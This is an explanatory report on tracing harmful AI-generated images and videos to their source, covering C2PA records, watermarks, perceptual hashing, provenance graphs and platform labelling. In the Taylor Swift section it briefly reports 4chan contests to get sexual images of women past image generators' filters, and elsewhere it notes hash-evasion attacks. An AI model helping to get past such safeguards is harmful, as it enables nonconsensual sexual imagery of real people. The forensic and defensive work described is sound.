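# Tracing the Origin of Harmful AI-Generated Content Across Platforms

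## What tracing AI-generated content involves

Tracing AI-generated content means working back from an image, video, recording or text found online to its origin. Investigators usually start with a copy, often a poor one, and may trace it to a piece of software, a customer account, a social media profile or a person. Their methods come from digital forensics, network analysis and journalism, and demand for them has grown as realistic synthetic media have become cheap to make.

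Take an invented but ordinary case. A man pays for a commercial video generator and orders ten seconds of a mayor accepting an envelope of cash. He trims the clip on his phone, adds a fake news banner and posts it in a closed messaging group. One member saves the file and uploads it to TikTok. Another records the screen while the clip plays and puts the recording on X. A stranger finds the TikTok version and reposts it on Facebook, where a reporter sees it two days later. The reporter can ask four things:

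1. Which model generated the video?
2. Which account ordered it from the provider, the company that runs the model as a service and holds its users' records?
3. Which account was the first poster, meaning the first to put the video on a given platform?
4. Which person or organisation is behind those accounts?

Identifying the model that generated a piece of content does not identify the customer who used it, because a popular model has millions of customers. An examiner can sometimes tie a photograph to one device, because a camera's sensor has small defects that recur in every picture and the camera writes its model and the time into the file. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that generated images have no such link to a device. The name of the tool can also mislead, since some services resell other companies' models and could substitute a cheaper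 one without telling customers. For *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies bought 605 clips from 19 video models through a reselling gateway, whose final job records did not identify the upstream model.

The customer's name also does not identify who spread the video. The man in the example posted it only in the closed group. Three other people, none of whom made it, were the first to post it on TikTok, X and Facebook. A reporter who finds all three still cannot trace the video to the provider's customer unless one of them explains where it came from.

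Tracing content to an account does not establish who is responsible for it, because people share accounts and lose control of them. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that an institution must still connect a technical link to somebody's conduct before it assigns responsibility. Guesses about who is behind an account can go badly wrong. In December 2025, a synthetic news report of a coup in France drew over twelve million views on TikTok and Facebook. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, President Macron saw growing foreign influence on political debate. The maker turned out to be a 17-year-old school student in Burkina Faso who, Seneweb reported, wanted money and had earned seven euros. In an interview carried in Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets*, he denied belonging to the Burkinabe junta's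 online propaganda group. This is his own claim, and finding him did not by itself settle whether an organisation was behind him.

### Marks, traces and outside records

The evidence inside a file consists of marks that somebody added on purpose and traces that software left by accident. The marks include visible logos, plain metadata, signed provenance records and watermarks. Signed provenance records are digitally signed metadata on how a file was made and edited, and the main standard for them is C2PA. Watermarks are signals in the picture or sound that people cannot perceive but a matching detector can read. Accidental traces include the statistical regularities that a model leaves in its output, known as a model fingerprint, and the particular encoding settings that a service uses for its files.

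A surviving mark can identify the provider outright, but this depends on the provider's cooperation and the reader's trust in whoever applied the mark. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid signed record does not prove the content true. Accidental traces require no cooperation, but they show only a statistical resemblance to a model's output, and an examiner needs samples of that output for comparison. Technology companies promoted detectors of both kinds in summer 2026. EBU (2026), the alliance of public broadcasters, found that the tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok look for marks and are built around each company's own products. Nvidia's video detector looks for accidental traces, so it should work across many models, but EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

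Further evidence exists outside the file. A provider may have a log of the account, the prompt and the payment. A platform has upload times, network addresses and records of which accounts follow and reshare one another. Compressing the file does not affect these records, but private companies hold them and do not keep them forever.

Open-weight models remove much of this evidence. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can run or alter the model without a provider. One example is Wan 2.2, a video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. Someone who runs such a model on their own machine needs no customer account, creates no provider log and can leave out the component that adds a watermark. Investigators may still be able to identify the model from accidental traces, but there is no provider account to find, so they have to trace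 the content directly to the people who posted it.

### What the file loses on the way

The mayor video holds the most evidence of its origin when it leaves the generator. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. Some had only plain metadata, while others combined metadata, a signed record and a watermark.

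Editing threatens the signed record first, because its signature depends on a hash, a short code computed from the file's data. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that any re-encoding or format conversion invalidates the hash, even when the image looks unchanged. An editing program that supports C2PA can write a new record that covers the edit. If the man's phone app doesn't support it, the chain of records ends there. A watermark is more likely to survive a trim and an added banner, but it may not. EBU cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. The banner can also interfere with detectors that rely on how the whole clip looks. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) added a synthetic news badge to both generated and real clips,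 converted their format, halved their frame size and lowered their frame rate. As these changes accumulated, the fine-tuned multimodal models it tested became more likely to label every clip real.

Platforms then re-encode whatever users upload. Liu, Luan and colleagues measured this on real uploads in *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) and found, for example, that X limits video to 720 lines and 30 frames a second, while TikTok allows 1,080 lines and 60 frames. Metadata seldom survives the upload. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one clip from OpenAI's Sora generator on eight platforms, and all eight removed the signed record. Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated the test on four platforms in September 2026. Most marks were gone from the content they could download, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find their own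 companies' marks. TikTok had also added its own signed records to content it had labelled. The sample was small and came from a single account, but the results are consistent with watermarks outlasting metadata.

Recompression also weakens accidental traces. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, a classifier choosing among six video models was right 83.9% of the time on raw files and 45.3% after uniform re-encoding. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so some traces survived. The two figures are not directly comparable, because on raw files the classifier could also use fields in the container, the wrapper around the video stream, which were no longer available after re-encoding.

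The screen recording on X is even harder to trace because it is a new file, and its metadata describes the device that made the recording. OpenAI says that screenshots are among the everyday actions that destroy signed records, but that watermarks can survive them better. The EBU found that Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen. Accidental traces are also hard to detect after content is recaptured. In results gathered by Jia and colleagues, established detectors based on frequency patterns or image reconstruction identified between 0.1% and 46.3% of recaptured fakes.

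Each repost compresses the video again and may remove the text that accompanied it. ADF Magazine describes an AI-generated video story about a French aid worker's arrest for spying in Burkina Faso. It first appeared on YouTube with a notice calling it a "work of fiction", but the notice was lost as the video spread across Facebook, TikTok and X. Each repost also adds an entry to the platform's log, and the account and time it records are useful for tracing.

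### Detection, attribution and error rates

Detection means deciding whether content is AI-generated. Attribution means naming its source, which may be a model, a provider, an account or a person. Success at detection is weak evidence of success at attribution. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) treats the two as separate tasks for AI-written financial text and finds that identifying the exact generator becomes substantially less reliable after the text is paraphrased.

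*Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines three measures for a scheme in which a provider embeds a different watermark for each user. The true detection rate is the share of a user's output that the method recognises as the service's. The true attribution rate is the share that it both recognises and assigns to the right user. The false detection rate is the share of content not made by AI that the method wrongly recognises as the service's. The method identifies an account, although Jiang and colleagues describe attribution as finding who created the content.

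The same measures apply to any tracing method under more general names. The true positive rate is the share of content from a given source that the method assigns to that source. The false positive rate is the share of content from other sources that the method assigns to it. For detection, the source is AI of any kind.

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations when the thing sought is rare. Jia and colleagues work through a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, on a stream where 1% of items are synthetic. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are synthetic and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 90 of its 189 flags, about 48%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of synthetic items, the share of correct flags is

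π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Those assumed rates are optimistic for video that has been reposted online. Liu and colleagues ran 18 detectors on 10,000 clips, each re-encoded between one and twenty times to imitate reposting. At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector caught 14.1% of the fakes. With those rates, only about one flag in eight would be correct on the stream just described. The same detector's overall ability to rank fakes above real clips fell to near chance within five re-encodings. Some of the detectors' general weakness was present before any re-encoding, because they had not been built for some of the generators and subject matter.

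Account attribution also becomes harder as the number of users grows. Suppose an unrelated photograph has a probability *p* of matching any one user's watermark, and the provider has *s* users with independently chosen watermarks. Jiang and colleagues show that the chance of a false match with at least one user is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. With *p* at one in a billion and 100 million users, that limit is nearly 10%. A provider with many users therefore needs an extremely low error rate for each account before a match is strong evidence. Model attribution can also produce false matches, because a method that can choose only among known models will pick one of them even when the real source is not on the list.

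People often give negative results too much weight. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that its tool can return "not detected" for AI-generated content if the metadata was stripped, the watermark degraded, or the content came from an older model or another company's product. A missing label on a social media post is even weaker evidence that the content isn't AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms labelled only 36 of 59 test uploads, although most of the files carried standard marks.

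### The harms and the people who trace them

The type of harm determines which of the four questions matters most. Sexual images made without the subject's consent are among the most common harms, and the tools are easy to find. *Briefing defending against doxxing and data brokers* (2026), from the digital deception publication Indicator, counted 11,000 advertisements for "nudifier" apps on Meta's platforms since February. A victim generally wants the images removed and the person responsible identified, and may care little which model made them. With child sexual abuse material, police also have to establish whether a real child is in danger, and the law in most countries bars journalists from collecting the files. Fraud with cloned voices or faces leaves a payment trail as well as the media. In covert influence campaigns, the main aim is to identify the organisation responsible, and unmasking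 a single account may prove very little about it.

No one tracing this content starts with all the evidence. Platforms can see uploads and reshares on their own services but not activity on other platforms. AI providers can search their customer records if their systems generated the content and they can recognise it. Police can use legal orders to obtain records from both, within their jurisdiction.

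Journalists and independent researchers mostly have to work with public copies of the content and whatever detection tools companies offer. Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required generative AI companies to provide such tools, though some providers have a later deadline in Europe. In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen providers for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

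## Finding and preserving the earliest copy

The reporter who finds the mayor video on Facebook has one of its worst copies. Each repost may have removed metadata and context and lowered the picture quality, so an examiner could learn more from the TikTok upload or the file in the messaging group. Replies to an earlier post may also show where the clip came from. Investigators therefore look for the earliest copy before they test anything, and they save what they find as they go, because users delete posts and platforms remove them.

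### Saving the evidence

Investigators start with the copy they already have. They download the file in the best quality the platform offers, since taking a screenshot or sending it through a chat app would re-encode it. They also save the page it appears on, including the address, caption, replies, displayed time and the account's numeric ID, which stays the same when the owner changes the display name. A public web archive can hold a second copy of the page outside the investigator's control. Suspected child sexual abuse material is an exception. Anyone who comes across it should report it to the police or a hotline and not save it.

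The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash of each saved file and record the time in UTC. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British regulator Ofcom, explains that changing a single pixel produces a completely different cryptographic hash. If a court's expert later recomputes the hash and gets the same value, the file has not changed since the investigator hashed it. The hash does not prove when the investigator computed it or that the file came from the platform. Submitting the hash to an outside timestamping service on the same day establishes the date.

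The investigator then searches for other copies and sorts them by time. Platform times are fairly reliable because the company's servers set them, but the time shown may not be when the content was uploaded. Facebook lets the managers of a page backdate a post. On Telegram, the administrator of a channel can replace the picture in an old message, which keeps its original date and gains only an "edited" label. YouTube shows when a video became public, which may be long after the upload. On X and TikTok, the investigator can check the time shown against the long number in a post's address, which encodes the time of creation. Times stored in a file's plain metadata are much weaker evidence because anyone can edit them.

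Reverse image search gives another kind of date, which is when the search engine added a picture to its image database. According to Ofcom, these databases usually record that date and the address where the search engine found the picture. The picture was online by then, but it may have been there for months before the search engine found it.

### Matching copies with perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash cannot find other versions of a picture, because every re-encoding changes it. Search tools use perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same after small edits. Ofcom illustrates a simple kind on a grid of 25 squares. With 64 squares, the method works like this:

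1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it to a grid of 8 × 8 cells.
2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 cells.
3. Going row by row, write 1 for each cell brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.
4. Count the positions at which two pictures' codes differ. This count is the Hamming distance.
5. Treat the pictures as a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

Here are invented codes for one frame of the mayor video, taken from the TikTok and Facebook copies:

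| Row | TikTok copy | Facebook copy | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00111100 | 00111101 | 1 |
| 2 | 00111100 | 00111100 | 0 |
| 3 | 00011000 | 00011000 | 0 |
| 4 | 01111110 | 01111110 | 0 |
| 5 | 11111111 | 11111111 | 0 |
| 6 | 11111011 | 11111111 | 1 |
| 7 | 01100110 | 01100110 | 0 |
| 8 | 01100110 | 01111110 | 2 |

The codes differ in 4 of 64 bits. In the guide to the software library imghash, a distance of up to 5 for simple codes of this length means a very likely duplicate, and up to 10 means probably similar, so these two frames match. No threshold suits every purpose, according to the guide. Meta's PDQ, which is common on large platforms, makes a 256-bit code from the picture's broad patterns of light and dark. Its documentation, quoted on the code site pkg.go.dev, sets the threshold at 31 bits.

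Different pictures sometimes have the same or nearly the same code, which is called a collision. If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated 64-bit codes would fall within 10 bits of each other about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through a billion pictures would return about ten false matches. Lowering the threshold from 10 bits to 5 would remove nearly all of them but would also miss more real copies.

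Perceptual hashes of unrelated photographs are more alike than random strings of bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr images. With pHash, a popular 64-bit method, the pairs differed by 31 bits on average, but the closest pair differed by only 6. Random 64-bit strings would almost never come that close in 50 million comparisons, though a few of the pairs may have been near-copies. Adding the same black border to all the pictures lowered the average to 27 bits. A fake news banner pasted onto many unrelated clips could have a similar effect.

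For these reasons, Young and colleagues recommend that a person check possible matches. They also point out that a minor edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its hash, so matching copies may have different meanings.

Missed copies are the more common problem in tracing. McKeown and Buchanan also made altered versions of 250,000 of the images and compared each with its original. The table shows their averages converted into bits.

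| Edit | pHash (of 64) | PDQ (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.3 | 2 |
| Visible logo in a corner | 8 | 26 |
| 5% cropped from each edge | 11 | 83 |
| Black border added | 17 | 101 |
| Mirrored | 31 | 127 |

Compression barely changes a picture's perceptual hash, so hash matching suits reposted content. But a light crop moves the average picture far beyond PDQ's matching threshold of 31, and a mirrored picture matches the original no better than an unrelated one would. An investigator can find some of these altered copies by searching with several versions of the picture, including a mirrored one and one without its border or banner.

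People can also deliberately make changes to a picture that are too small to see but stop its hash from matching. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) cites earlier work that found both PDQ and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash for known abuse images, vulnerable to such evasion. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight hashes based on machine learning. Attackers who knew the full system escaped matching 98.6% of the time on average, and attackers without access to its inner workings did so 20.6% of the time. Sun and colleagues' proposed defence cut these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. However, part of the defence requires imperceptibly strengthening a picture before it is first published. A photographer or a platform can do that, but an investigator cannot do it for a harmful image that has already been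 released.

### Reconstructing the family tree of copies

A successful search produces a set of related pictures in no particular order. Image phylogeny is the attempt to work out from the pictures themselves which came from which, and it usually produces a tree. A provenance graph also allows for composites, which have more than one parent, such as a fake with the background of one photograph and a face from another.

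*Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (Moreira, Bharati and colleagues, 2018) describes the first fully automatic system for tracing how pictures in large collections derive from one another. The system describes each picture by up to 5,000 small distinctive patches, so it can find a picture that shares only one object with the query, which a hash of the whole image would miss. It then searches again using the less similar results as new queries, to find the pictures from which the query's own sources were made. It links pictures by counting the patches that each pair shares in a consistent arrangement. To decide which came first, it warps and recolours picture A to fit picture B, measures how much information the two have in common, and repeats the process from B to A. The direction with the higher value is the more likely direction of editing.

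For 65 test cases hidden among more than a million pictures, the top 50 search results contained 90.7% of the related images on average. The system was much worse at working out the order of editing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 for including the right pictures and 0.35 for drawing the right arrows between them. Moreira and colleagues also tested it on contests from the Reddit forum Photoshop battles, where users edit one another's images and the comment threads show the true order. There it scored 0.04 for arrows, even though it received all the related pictures in advance. Some of the parent images were missing, and some users had replied with a picture linked to its parent only by a joke. Reversible edits, such as a change of brightness, are also difficult because they leave little sign of which version came first.

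Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, infer direction from a different clue. A JPEG that someone has edited and saved again holds traces of two rounds of compression, while its source holds traces of one. They tested their method on the Reddit collection, which failed downloads had reduced from 184 graphs to 171. Given all the related pictures, it scored 0.26 for arrows, compared with 0.08 for both Moreira's system and the method from *Image Provenance Analysis via Graph Encoding with Vision Transformer* (2024).

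When Lai and colleagues' system also had to find the pictures, its score rose to 0.59, but only because it could look up relationships already stored in its database. Without them it scored 0.40. An investigator with a new fake usually has no such database. The system had also been trained on other graphs from the same collection. The compression clue may be weaker on social media, where every upload adds a round of compression.

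Even a perfect tree would show the order of editing, not the order of posting. Someone may post a cropped version on Monday and the full picture on Friday. The full picture would sit at the root of the tree, although the cropped one appeared first, so investigators need to check the tree against the platforms' timestamps. The tree is most useful for ruling out accounts. For example, an account whose copy includes another user's banner did not post the original.

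### What hides the first copy

The earliest copy an investigator can find is often not the first. The mayor video began in a closed messaging group, which search engines cannot index. Instagram stories disappear from public view after a day, and 4chan, an anonymous message board, deletes old threads as new ones push them out. A poster may delete the first upload once it attracts attention. Replies, quotations and archived pages sometimes preserve the address and time of a missing post. Where they don't, an investigator may have to estimate the origin from how the content spread.

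Moderation also removes evidence. In May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. This should spare victims many reposts, but it leaves fewer public copies for outsiders to compare. The platform may still have the upload records.

Outside researchers have also lost much of their access to platform data. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many newsrooms used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most commercial newsrooms.

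The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers access to data. Under Article 40, qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit groups, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Since 29 October 2025, academics vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request non-public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

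These rights help little in tracing a single post. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, and vetting takes far longer than a fake takes to spread. Smaller sites such as 4chan don't have to give researchers this access. In 2026, a university team can use the law to study how synthetic videos spread on TikTok, but a reporter looking for the first copy of one video still depends mostly on public search and on people who saved it.

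### The Taylor Swift images of January 2024

In late January 2024, sexual AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread on X. Gizmodo reported that one stayed up for 17 hours and drew 45 million views before X banned the account that had shared the original image.

The news site 404 Media first reported that the images had reached X from a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women, as quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. 404 Media's follow-up, *Microsoft Makes Swift Changes to AI Tool*, named both 4chan and a Telegram channel as sources. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, then found that the images had appeared on 4chan in early January and moved to Telegram and then to X, according to BNN Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) described how the images came out of daily competitions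 that 4chan users had held for weeks to get sexual pictures of famous women past the filters of image generators.

News outlets reported this finding with different degrees of confidence. Bloomberg wrote that the images "originated" in the challenge, while CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* used "likely" and The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) used "probably". The cautious wording is better because Graphika could date only the copies it found, and a closed group might have had the images earlier.

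The evidence about which tool made the images was less direct. 404 Media found that people in these communities were using Microsoft's Designer, and Microsoft tightened the product's protections after the reports. The company said it was investigating, which does not confirm that Designer made these images. Bloomberg listed OpenAI's DALL-E among the competition's other targets.

None of this identified the person who made the images. The owner of the banned account had posted on X, the last platform in the known trail, and could have taken the picture from Telegram like anyone else. Graphika had traced the images to a community on 4chan, where people post without registering an account. To identify an individual, an investigator would have needed private records, such as 4chan's logs of network addresses or an AI provider's record of who had requested the images.

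## Reading signed provenance records

Once investigators have the earliest copy they can find, they check it for a signed provenance record, which can be read in seconds and can identify the tool that made the file. Suppose the man in the mayor case emailed the generator's original file to a friend before he trimmed it, and the friend now gives that file to the reporter. Its record is probably intact, so the reporter can read it with a free checking tool, whereas the copies on TikTok, X and Facebook have probably lost theirs.

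### What a manifest contains

C2PA is short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group behind the standard, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The public name for its records is Content Credentials. In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) sets out how software builds a record, which it calls a manifest. For the mayor video, the generator would do the following:

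1. It writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. C2PA requires at least one on how the file began. For AI output, this includes a code such as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other assertions can hold a thumbnail or details of the software.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the video data and stores it in another assertion. This hash binds the manifest to the file.
3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a claim, together with the name of the software.
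4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only a holder of the private key could have produced it.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose public key this is. It may also add a timestamp from an independent service.
6. It embeds all of this in the video file.

Someone who replaced the mayor's face would change the video's hash. If they then updated the stored hash to match, the assertion containing it would no longer match the claim, and updating the claim would invalidate the signature. They could sign the altered video with their own key, but the new certificate would not carry the generator's name.

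An editing program that supports C2PA keeps the old manifest when it saves a new version. It lists the earlier file as an "ingredient" and adds a manifest with a new hash, so the reporter can trace the file's history back one tool at a time. The program may delete some older assertions, such as a location, but it must record the deletion. It must not delete the list of edits or the hash that binds the manifest to the file.

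The hash does not have to cover the whole file. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location out of the hash. They changed the location in one picture, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. Even when the hash covers ordinary metadata, the signer does not vouch for its accuracy. C2PA attributes to the signer only the assertions that the claim lists as "created", so investigators should look for places and times in those assertions.

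### Certificates and security levels

Anyone can make a certificate with any name on it, so a checking tool looks for the issuing authority on a trust list. C2PA keeps a list of approved authorities, which may issue certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme.

Each product in the programme also has one of two assurance levels, which the authority writes into the certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the level as a measure of confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the private key, according to *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* from SSL.com, a company that sells the certificates. Level 1 suits software such as editing programs and AI services, so the mayor video's generator would probably have a level 1 certificate. An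 individual phone or camera can have a lower level than its model's maximum.

Young and colleagues associate enforcement of these levels with version 2.3, but the programme had two levels from its launch. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* announced that the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one. Young and colleagues see the levels as a way for checking tools to separate strong records from weak ones. They consider records from a conventional offline camera too easy to manipulate for high-confidence results, unless the camera has a secure chip area for signing. Golaszewski and colleagues trust the programme less because it relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine their source code.

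### Checking a record

A checking tool, or validator, tests each part of the manifest and reports a code for the result. These are the main failures the reporter might see with the mayor video:

| Check | Failure code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Can the tool find the manifest? | manifest.inaccessible | The file points to a record stored elsewhere, which the tool cannot reach |
| Is the claim complete? | claim.malformed | The software wrote the record badly, or something damaged it |
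| Does the certificate lead to the trust list? | signingCredential.untrusted | No authority on the tool's lists vouches for the signer |
| Does the signature fit the claim? | claimSignature.mismatch | The claim or signature has changed since signing |
| Was the certificate in date? | claimSignature.outsideValidity | The signing date falls outside the certificate's period |
| Has the issuer withdrawn the certificate? | signingCredential.ocsp.revoked | The issuer no longer stands behind the key |
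| Do the assertions fit the claim? | assertion.hashedURI.mismatch | A statement in the record has changed |
| Does the video fit its stored hash? | assertion.bmffHash.mismatch | The video has changed, or the manifest belongs to another file |

A file with no manifest produces none of these failures. A mismatch between the video and its hash is weak evidence of deception, because a website that recompresses the clip but keeps the manifest would cause the same error.

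C2PA grades manifests as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the format's rules. A valid manifest is well-formed and has a correct signature made while the certificate was in date, and the tool checking it has not found that the issuer revoked the certificate. A trusted manifest is valid and has a certificate that traces back to an authority on the tool's trust list. The distinction matters for attribution because a forger with a home-made certificate may be able to produce a valid manifest but not a trusted one.

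An unaltered file can fail validation after its signing certificate expires. If the manifest has a trusted timestamp, the tool checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, so the record can outlast the certificate. Without a trusted timestamp, the tool checks the certificate against today's date. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

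A passing result can also be misleading. Checking whether an issuer has revoked a certificate is optional, and C2PA classes a skipped check as informational, not as a failure. Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced timestamps without the tools detecting the change, and they found approved tools that gave different results for the same image. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they report that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. A careful reporter runs the file through more than one tool, saves the full list of codes and looks for independent evidence of the date.

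### What a valid record proves

A valid and trusted record is strong evidence of who signed the file and that its protected parts have not changed since, but it does not establish that the content is true. C2PA (2025) describes the check as a test of whether the information is well-formed and free from tampering. If someone used a C2PA camera to photograph a screen playing the mayor video, the new file could have a genuine record of a photograph taken by that camera.

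For the untouched clip, the signature would normally identify the company behind the generator. How much the reporter learns about the model depends on what the company included. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes an assertion specifically for AI disclosure, which covers the model's provenance and the degree of human oversight. C2PA says another feature can mark which parts of a picture AI changed, which would help with a real photograph in which someone had generated only the envelope of cash.

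The record would probably not name the man who ordered the video. In January 2024, version 2.0 of the core standard removed the places to identify people and the section on verifiable credentials, a format for digital proof of identity. It also introduced a trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software.

C2PA's version history calls this a "philosophical change" and does not give privacy as the reason, though privacy was a recognised problem. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that some users of the standard want creators' identities always attached to their work, but not all creators want to be identified. It also cites C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, which includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. A signed name on footage of a protest could help a newspaper verify the footage and also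 help the police find the person who filmed it.

CAWG's *Identity Assertion* still lets people sign their work, through a separate add-on with which a named person or organisation signs selected assertions using their own credential. Checking tools treat this signature as independent of the one from the camera or program. The add-on is useful to a photographer who wants credit, but someone making a fake to damage a mayor has no reason to use it.

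### Nikon's faulty signatures

A valid signature can point to the wrong source if the device signs something it shouldn't. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera add C2PA records to pictures. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture containing material from a camera without C2PA. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the fault, also got the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

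Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. In an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon told customers that it would revoke the certificates it had issued. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November.

Revocation did not solve the problem, because it works only if verification tools check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) made this point in September, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites still accepted the falsified images. When Golaszewski and colleagues later tested the signed AI image, Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

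Revocation also cannot distinguish a genuine photograph from a forgery signed with the same certificate. To assess a suspicious picture with a Nikon record from those weeks, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the original raw file or shots taken around the same time with the same camera.

### What platforms keep and show

Most people never open a checking tool, so they depend on platforms to read the record and display a label. When The Washington Post tested eight platforms with a Sora video, only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and its notice was hard to find.

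Indicator has run two larger tests of labelling. One, reported in October 2025, covered 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none of the other AI videos in the test. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

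Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) reports a test of platform labelling that used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the October test, but the two tests used different material, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

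Some files lack a C2PA record because the generator doesn't add one. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to files from its meta.ai service, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, explains that Meta AI instead uses a plain IPTC metadata field. OpenAI and Google put the same kind of information inside a C2PA record. Instagram recognised some of the Meta AI files, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't check that field.

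Users can also lose the record before they upload anything. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) found that saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it on another platform removed the metadata that many services use for labelling. Cropping had the same effect. In the March test, the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

A platform may have read a file's provenance record even if it shows no label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it. So a platform might have stored the generator's name when the first copy arrived, even if the public copy has no record. An investigator with legal powers can ask the company to preserve any such data along with the upload logs.

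Reporters have to rely on what is displayed, which varies by platform. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains that LinkedIn puts a "CR" badge on images with verified Content Credentials. Selecting the badge can show the software or camera, the creation date and the organisation that issued the credentials. Meta's "AI info" panel shows why the company applied the label and whether AI created or only modified the content. If the same fake is on LinkedIn and a Meta platform, the LinkedIn copy may be the better place to look for a tool's name, even if it was posted later.

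### Recovering a stripped record

C2PA cannot stop someone from deleting a manifest, as C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance. The standard does, however, allow a company to keep a copy elsewhere and to find it again from the content. Suppose the generator's company had done this for the mayor video:

1. When the video is made, the company stores its manifest in an online database, called a manifest repository.
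2. The company also puts an invisible watermark in the video that carries the manifest's identifier.
3. TikTok removes the manifest, but the watermark survives.
4. The reporter uploads the TikTok copy to a recovery tool, which reads the identifier and fetches the stored manifest.
5. The tool checks the manifest's signature, and the reporter compares its thumbnail with the clip.

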